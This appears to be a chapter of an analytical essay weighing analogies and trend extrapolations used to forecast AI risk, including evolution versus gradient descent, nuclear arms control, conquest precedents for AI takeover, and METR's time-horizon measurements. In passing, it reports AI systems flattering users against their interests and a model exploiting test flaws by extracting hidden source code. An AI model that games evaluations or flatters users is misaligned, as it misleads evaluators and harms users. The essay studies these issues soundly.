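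Cowen also argued, in the episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), that those who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, partly agreed in a reply that Cowen published as *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). Ngo accepted that researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. His own paper aimed to show that the idea of AI systems seeking power against people's wishes was a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority.

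## Arguments by analogy

Ngo wanted to show that a hypothesis was credible enough to investigate, which is a weaker claim than that it is probable. Darwin described his case for natural selection in similar terms. In an 1860 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding helped make his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that he could therefore test whether it explained the facts.

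An analogy infers a feature of a new case from one or a few earlier cases, whereas a base rate needs many cases, including those that turned out differently. Seymour could give Kahneman a base rate because he knew of several textbook teams. If he had known of only one, that team's experience would have been useful only to the extent that he understood what had delayed it and could tell whether Kahneman's team would meet the same obstacle.

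The argument has a simple form.

1. A and B both have feature P.
2. A also has feature Q.
3. Therefore B probably has Q too.

Philosophers call A the source and B the target. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made mice's tails curl into an S. Only morphine had done that before. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then people showed he was right.

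### Which similarities count

An argument of the same form can be worthless. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next. But things don't have a definite number of properties, so we can change the percentage by dividing the properties differently, and whoever makes the argument usually picks the list. Some similarities even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Mars today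 is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the warmer Mars was the better candidate because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The two that matter most here are that the shared features must be causally connected to Q in the source, and that nothing essential to that connection may be known to be missing from the target. The causal condition is a little too strict, because it would rule out Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning. Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory in twelve respects and points attracted that electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve resemblances and the attraction to points.

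Bartha (2009) proposed a looser version of the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning*. He first requires prior association, a clear connection between P and Q in the source, which can be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He also requires potential for generalisation, meaning some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

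Geometry gives a clean example. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. We might guess by analogy that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. One proof for a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$ uses the inequality

$$\sqrt{ab} \le \frac{a+b}{2},$$

where the two sides are equal only if $a = b$. The perimeter fixes the right-hand side, so the area $ab$ is largest for a square. To see whether the analogy holds, we ask whether anything in this proof fails in three dimensions. A box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ has faces of area $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$. Those areas add up to half the surface area $S$, and their product is the square of the volume $V$. The inequality also holds for three numbers, so

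$$V^{2/3} = \sqrt[3]{ab \cdot bc \cdot ca} \le \frac{ab+bc+ca}{3} = \frac{S}{6},$$

and the volume is largest when all the faces are equal, which makes the box a cube. Boxes differ from rectangles in plenty of ways, but none of these differences affects the inequality.

### Contraception and training

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could lead to a child. He and Nate Soares later made the comparison between natural selection and AI training central to a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that training is likely to give AI systems aims that nobody intended.

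The source of the analogy is the evolution of human desires, and the target is gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI system. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whatever direction would have improved its output. Both are blind processes that keep whatever produces the right outward behaviour. Evolution produced creatures whose desires differ from what it selected for.

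Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to the book. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before they could have understood what it was, so selection gave them an urge to hide nuts rather than a plan for having descendants. Similarly, a taste for sugar was much easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition, and it worked well enough until people could manufacture sweets. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one after "a technological upgrade". If AI systems are similar, their good behaviour while they have few options is weak evidence of what they will do when they have more.

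Some critics deny that human desires diverged far from reproduction. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence made humans vastly more numerous, and that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of extinct ones. But we know of only one species that ever built cities, so the missing ruins may just mean that such intelligence is rare. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) argues that selection favours traits, not particular molecules, and that most people do want there to be future people like themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that a desire for children is not quite a desire to pass on genes, and that technology will keep widening the gap between the two.

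A commenter under *The evolution argument sucks* noted that people produce babies at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum, so whether we call them aligned with evolution is a matter of interpretation. That seems right, so the case of human evolution shows a partial mismatch. Whether a partial mismatch would be tolerable in a very powerful AI system would depend on the system's other goals.

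The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when the abilities of AI systems leap ahead and the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who expect it often cite how quickly humans gained abilities beyond those evolution had built into them. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, questioned whether this comparison applies to AI at all. He attributes the speed of human progress to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add to it. AI developers adjust the network itself, rather than training it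 for a billion steps, deleting it, and keeping only a slight change to the design of the next one. Pope therefore sees no comparable store of wasted learning that could suddenly become available.

The historical part of this explanation is open to doubt. Many animals teach their young or learn by imitation, and beavers inherit dams, so it isn't obvious why only humans advanced so quickly. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems did the research. He thinks we should forecast that from what we know of AI research, without assuming it would look like human evolution.

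Pope makes a similar argument about aims. In his view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs in different environments, because each brain learns afresh from its own life. He therefore denies that contraception shows a trained system failing after a distribution shift. The argument works better for what people learn than for what they inherit. Genes fix the liking for sugar, for example, and people now live in surroundings unlike those in which it evolved.

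He illustrates the general point with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers might worry about their own cars until they learned that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and had fitted landmines as hubcaps. In Bartha's terms, the prior association between the landmines and the explosions is clear, but it has no potential for generalisation to other companies' cars.

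Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution in some ways. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that evolution had to build the brain from a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think this makes the outlook worse. Because the genome had so little room, the simplest solution was sometimes to make people who really were friendly, whereas gradient descent has room to store a vast number of ways of appearing friendly. *The evolution argument sucks* treats the same difference as a reason for hope. It argues that no genome could guarantee that an adult will want something as abstract as genetic fitness, so evolution's failure to do this is extremely weak evidence that people will fail when they train the network directly.

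The difference doesn't fully support either conclusion. It removes one reason why evolution missed its target, but we can't infer from it what gradient descent will produce. The analogy still illustrates a more general point, which another commenter under the same essay made without mentioning evolution: good results in training don't show how a system achieves them, so they are a poor guide to its behaviour in new conditions.

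Evidence from AI systems themselves is better than another example from biology. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are not rooted in evidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some. AI systems have flattered users even when it harmed them, which they attribute to training that could not distinguish what helps people from what people approve of. Flattery is far less serious than extinction, but it is a case of training producing an aim that developers did not want, if "aim" is the right word.

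### Uranium and software

People who want a treaty on AI point to the success of limits on nuclear weapons. They argue that if rival powers could agree to limit the most powerful weapon of their time, they could agree to limit advanced AI. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine countries have them. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and most members without nuclear weapons let international inspectors check their nuclear material.

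The analogy depends on what made it possible to control nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war helped, and so did American and Soviet pressure on allies. But inspection depends on the fact that a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Making these materials takes special plants that are hard to hide for long. Inspectors can also weigh the materials, which cannot be copied.

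Training the most capable AI systems, like building a nuclear bomb, depends on scarce physical inputs. It takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and watch the buildings, so the analogy supports the idea that governments could verify a limit on training. The fit is imperfect, because physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

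The analogy with nuclear weapons fails once a system has been trained, because the system is then a file. A thief can copy it without removing the original, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. An inspector who found every copy today could not rule out new ones tomorrow. This is a critical difference in Bartha's sense, because the control of nuclear weapons relied on tracking material that can't be copied.

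Germs are a closer match than uranium in this respect, since they can also multiply from a small sample. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme. Defenders of AI treaties could still cite the ban as a precedent for agreement, but the Soviet programme is a discouraging precedent for compliance.

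Nuclear weapons also don't pursue aims of their own, so the treaty restrains the governments that might want to use them. If an AI system might act against whoever built it, every government has a selfish reason not to build it, which could make agreement easier than it was for nuclear weapons. But governments would have to believe in the danger, and they have seen no demonstration of it comparable to Hiroshima.

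### How the comparison changes the policy

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like...*, and warned against using them in law without reflection. He also described disputes about the internet in which the choice of analogy affected regulation. We can see this effect by comparing a few analogies and the assumption each one depends on.

| AI as | Policy it suggests | What would have to be true of AI |
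|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A treaty with inspections | It depends on something scarce that inspectors can count |
| Dangerous germs | Secure laboratories and bans on some experiments | One escape could spread beyond recall |
| New medicines | Trials before sale | Behaviour in the trial predicts behaviour afterwards |
| Electricity | Safety rules for each use | Accidents stay limited, so people can learn from them |

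Someone who says AI is like a medicine has in effect already decided that trials are informative, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and accordingly would rather make society resilient than keep the technology in few hands. They have other arguments for this, but a reader who started by comparing AI to nuclear weapons would probably find those arguments less natural.

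The choice of analogy matters within biology too. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient...* proposes that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like breeding animals. Breeders choose what they want and can respond to what they get. They wanted obedient dogs and mostly got them, but they also produced some bulldogs that can hardly breathe. This suggests that training will produce flaws, but gives much less reason to expect that it is bound to fail. The critical difference is that dogs have never been able to outwit their breeders, whereas an advanced AI might outwit its developers. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* instead compares training with how a child's inborn rewards shape the values it learns. The commenter finds this closer to the way language models learn and notes that it leads to different conclusions than the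 evolution analogy does.

A single source, such as evolution, can also support different conclusions depending on which of its features we use. Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine* that aliens would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, because natural selection would have made them too. Optimists reply that AI was not made by natural selection. An optimist can consistently say this and still worry that AI will acquire aims its developers did not intend, much as evolution produced humans who use contraception. Selfishness depends on competition between organisms, but unintended aims require only a process that selects on outward behaviour.

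### The consistency charge

People who reject electricity as a precedent for AI because the two are so different often cite evolution, or encounters between technologically unequal societies. But evolution is hardly more like AI development than electricity is, and Yudkowsky's own similarity rule would exclude both. Critics therefore accuse them of testing reassuring precedents more strictly than alarming ones.

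The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a version of this charge against the other side. Pope had written that if we understand why humans took off, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI, we should not cite evolution as evidence about the pace of AI at all. Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most or almost all arguments from reference classes, and that sceptics don't propose it as a general rule. A commenter on the post objected that EVO-Inc. and ordinary carmakers only look similar, and that we can't learn anything from a comparison when the causes are completely different.

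Pope's standard seems right, and Mowshowitz seems right about how much it would eliminate. If people managed electricity because faulty wires, like the Y2K fault, stay where they are while someone looks for them, the precedent is no evidence about a system that could hide its faults. It can still be evidence about other things, such as how long factories take to reorganise around a new machine. Either side can consistently use its own analogy and reject the other's if it can name the cause that its precedent shares with AI, but not if it only points out that the other side's precedent looks different.

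Another reply to the charge is that an analogy can show that an outcome is possible without showing that it is likely. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses conquest in this way. Small groups of Europeans conquered huge regions within a few years, though they had a minuscule share of the world's resources and their technology was better but "not that much better". Kokotajlo concluded that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and wrote that the cases may be suggestive about AI but prove nothing about it.

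The reply works against someone who says that the outcome cannot happen, provided the source contains whatever was supposed to prevent it. One conquest is enough to refute the claim that a small group can never defeat a society with far more people and wealth. Contraception refutes the claim that a process which rewards only one result must produce creatures that want only that result. It does not refute the claim that developers who watch a system and correct it can give it the aims they intend, because nobody was watching or correcting evolution.

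Even a claim of possibility therefore has to meet Bartha's conditions. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital before Cortés took it in 1521, and he had many thousands of local allies. If he could not have won without the epidemic, his victory does not show that superior skill can overcome greater numbers. Afonso de Albuquerque is a more useful example, because the Portuguese brought no such epidemic to the ports they seized around the Indian Ocean. Cortés's allies weaken the claim that his force was small, but they do not make the comparison irrelevant, because an AI system might also find human allies.

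The reply fails when the conclusion is about probability. Kokotajlo's cases are famous because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. To estimate how often small forces win, we would have to count expeditions like his too, which would mean calculating a base rate. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show more than possibility, at least for the claim in their title that everyone would die. Someone who cites electricity to show that AI will *probably* be manageable has the same problem, since one well-managed technology shows only that good management is possible.

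Showing that an outcome is possible also achieves little if "possible" means only that nothing rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from a stronger sort of plausibility, which requires some positive reason to single out one idea from the many that might be true. As part of his complaint about the sharp left turn, Pope asked why, without the analogy to evolution, anyone would single out the very specific idea that AI systems will suddenly become more general at the same moment as every safety method fails. The more limited worry that training can leave a system with aims its developers did not intend doesn't depend on the analogy, because people can look for such aims in existing systems.

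## Extending trends, and how such forecasts have turned out

A base rate measures only how often something has already happened. By extending a trend, we can forecast a value that nobody has seen, as Vinge did when he used the growth of computer hardware to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive. The forecast is good only if the process behind the trend continues. A child who is 102 cm tall at four and 138 cm at ten has grown 6 cm a year, and at that rate would be over two and a half metres tall at thirty. We know this won't happen because we have seen other children stop growing, but we have no fully developed examples of advanced AI from which to judge whether its trends will continue.

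### Curves that start alike

Suppose that a machine's output starts at 1 and doubles every year. We can compare this with output that starts the same way but levels off at a ceiling $K$, following the logistic curve

$$y = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,2^{-t}},$$

where $t$ is the number of years.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
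| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

If measurements are accurate only to within 10%, nobody can tell the first curve from the last until about year seven, when output has grown a hundredfold. Nobody can detect the ceiling of 10,000 until after year ten.

Early data isn't much help in estimating where a trend will level off. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit a curve that levels off to its measurements of AI because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early data would produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it is not evidence that the trend will continue without limit.

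A long record can mislead too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve rose faster than any exponential and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that day was a little over eight billion. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as people had fewer children.

### Fifty-three falling costs

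In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) carried out the most careful test of trend forecasts for ordinary technologies, using data on costs. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper, which ranged from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the few years before it, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, up to twenty years ahead.

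They treated the logarithm of the cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. The shocks never wear off, so a forecaster who looks further ahead has to allow for more of them. The forecaster also has to estimate $\mu$ from the last $m$ yearly changes, and a mistake in the slope does more damage every year. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error is

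$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

in units of the technology's usual yearly fluctuation (squared). The $\tau$ in the bracket comes from the shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ from the misjudged slope. With $m = 5$, the expression is 2.4 for one year ahead and 200 for twenty years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error grows about ninefold.

The actual squared errors were about twice this size. Farmer and Lafond found that a shock in one year tends to carry over partly into the next. Once they allowed for that, the errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the carry-over to make them match. More than eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, but there were fewer data at that range.

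In 2013 a solar module cost 82 cents per watt, and the price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond extended this trend and gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2024, their formula gives a central forecast of about 27 cents and a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. Modules sold for roughly 10 cents that year. The price fell, as forecast, but much faster than the central forecast, and the range was wide enough to include a substantial rise.

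Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies with hindsight. They looked at the whole record before dropping the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had gone up. An engineer forecasting the cost of nuclear power in 1960 could not have known to leave it out.

Agreement between forecasting methods is also limited evidence that they are right, because different methods can make similar errors. Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this rule with simple extrapolation over time and found that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's law only slightly better.

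These are all forecasts of cost, but the argument from precedent is about how people cope with new technology. In 2013, even a perfect forecast of solar module prices would not have shown how electricity grids would cope with the modules.

### Sudden jumps

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include some abrupt changes of trend, but they did not study these separately. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for such changes by the research group AI Impacts, which examined about 38 trends. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly equalled more than a century of progress, and another five equalled between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the trends behind them were too irregular for anyone to be sure.

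Nuclear weapons are the most familiar of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

Someone watching the right trend could have foreseen some of the jumps. The speed and range of planes improved fairly steadily after 1903, but at first none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. By 1919 planes could fly far enough, and the record jumped when Alcock and Brown crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI could likewise improve smoothly on every test and still change suddenly in what it can be used for.

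Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, were harder to foresee. Physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that no material could superconduct at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Within two years in the late 1980s, researchers found a ceramic that did so at more than 90. The theory, or what physicists took it to imply, failed outside the cases they knew, unlike the laws of motion, which can be trusted for a pendulum released from an angle nobody has tried.

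The size of a jump also depends on the curve we compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If we expect the size of ships to grow linearly or exponentially, she was about 400 years ahead of her time. But British warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, and if we extend that curve, she was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

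According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the frequency of past jumps can serve as a baseline for AI, adjusted for more specific evidence. About 32% of the trends it studied had at least one large, clear jump. Grace treats this as an upper bound, because the group had picked trends in which people suspected jumps. The average was one large jump per trend per thousand years, which would mean a 2% chance in any twenty years. That is probably too low for a modern trend, since most jumps came after 1800 and some records go back millennia. The two AI trends studied, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

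A finding that may be more useful is that fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of these at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI progress shouldn't assume that the old pace will resume afterward.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to forecast a change in the growth rate of the world economy. He used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He argued that growth had been roughly exponential for long periods, with rare transitions to a much faster rate, and he fitted two models to this history.

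| Mode | Doubling time, four-mode model | Doubling time, three-mode model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The four-mode model adds exponentials together. Hanson preferred the three-mode model, which lets one mode blend gradually into the next. The real economy doubles about every 15 years because, in this model, the shift from farming to industry is only half complete.

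To forecast the next mode, he looked at how much faster each mode had grown than the one before it. He counted the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. In the three-mode model, growth then sped up by factors of about 160, 240 and 150. He divided the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors and got a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

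Hanson later described the evidence more cautiously, writing in the abstract of another version of the paper only that it "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he proposed machine intelligence as the technology that could bring it about. In a passage from the article quoted by Econlib (2008), he described growth speeding up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The shorter times appear to be based on the 6.3-year doubling time in his model.

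The usual objection is that three or four cases are too few. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky found the argument interesting but would not accept it because the cases were so far apart. Hanson's other model shows how easily the forecast changes. It fits the same data almost equally well, but its speed-ups are factors of about 150, 270, 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Even that range is too narrow, because if we treat the logarithms of the four factors as draws from a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three hours to nearly five centuries.

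The method has one success to its credit. Someone in 1700 who knew the three-mode model's doubling times for brains, hunting and farming, and extrapolated from the two speed-ups so far, would have predicted that the next mode would double every four to six years. That is close to the model's figure of 6.3 years and within a factor of four of the economy's actual 15 years, even though the previous doubling time was nine centuries. This is impressive for such a crude rule, but it is a single success, and it assumes the forecaster already had Hanson's categories.

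Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted 22-fold. The industrial mode had already begun by 1900, so this tested whether the models could predict the growth of an existing mode, not the arrival of a new one. His dates for the next mode were less impressive. If industry produced only as much growth as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have come in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed by the time of the revised paper. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

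Hanson has since added a reason to expect the speed-up. He argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias) that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of workers grows slowly, and capital is of little use without them. If factories could also produce substitutes for nearly all workers, the economy might double every month or so. This argument deserves more weight than the pattern in the growth modes because people can check its claims about factories separately and it doesn't assume that farming resembles AI.

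### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known trend in AI itself comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays people to do the tasks and times them, then has each system attempt the same ones. If a task takes people a time $t$, METR assumes that the system's chance of success is

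$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

and finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results. The horizon is $h$, since the chance is one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person, when it finishes at all.

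The original estimate was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts. Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives two figures from METR's results up to April 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* gives one for models of 2024 and 2025. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and each trend continues for three years:

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after three years |
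|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 188 days | 900 hours, or about five months of full-time work |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 5,700 hours, or about three years of work |
| 2024 and 2025 only | 3.5 months | 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work |

So far the shorter series has given better forecasts. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes. If horizons doubled every seven months, the best system a year later would have had a horizon of 3.3 hours, and if they doubled every 3.5 months, nearly 11 hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. But a shorter series includes fewer models, so a short burst of progress can look like a lasting change.

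Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. This requires enough tasks that the system fails, and METR's suite has too few long tasks for the strongest models. When a model completes nearly every task, METR can't tell whether its horizon is slightly or far beyond the range of the suite. In the same month, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

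Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on just five difficult tasks.

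On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

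Some critics doubt that the straight line on METR's chart means much. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the formula METR assumes almost guarantees that a new model will continue the line if it solves one more task. This is partly right, because if the testers space their tasks evenly by doublings of length, and each model solves a few more than the last, the horizon will seem to grow exponentially. But the formula can't explain why models now solve tasks that take people many hours, when a few years ago they failed at tasks that take people a few minutes.

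A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained and mostly in software, and a program can check the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the METR trend with figures on OpenAI's and Google's own use of AI, and argues that the gap between benchmark and workplace is widening. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports some of the OpenAI figures. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

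These figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, far below the 16 hours or more on METR's suite. They also show success rates doubling or nearly tripling within months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which makes the growth rate hard to interpret. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon should not be read as the length of job a company can delegate. But a few months of such data do not clearly show that the real trend is slow.

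### A combined index

No single test covers the whole period, because models eventually answer nearly every question on a test correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI lists the best score as 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. iXBT reports that Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

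The index can show whether progress is speeding up, but its points have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say how many of them separate GPT-6 Astra from a system that could run a company or evade its developers.

One recent study suggests a much larger acceleration. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on the company's own index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, though with a lot of uncertainty. It also cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. If so, the choice of starting date accounts for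 some of the measured acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone who follows the public trend may therefore not notice a change of speed until months after it begins.

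### How the forecasters did

In the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction and answered many questions about the near future. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025.

In one question, the superforecasters and experts predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, including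 this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

The participants overestimated progress on making hydrogen with clean electricity and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The experts were more accurate on AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

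In its later *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In another survey that year, the median expert dated artificial general intelligence to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047, assuming it arrives this century. To qualify, AI had to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Past underestimates are a reason to expect an earlier date, but they don't show that 2050 is wrong.

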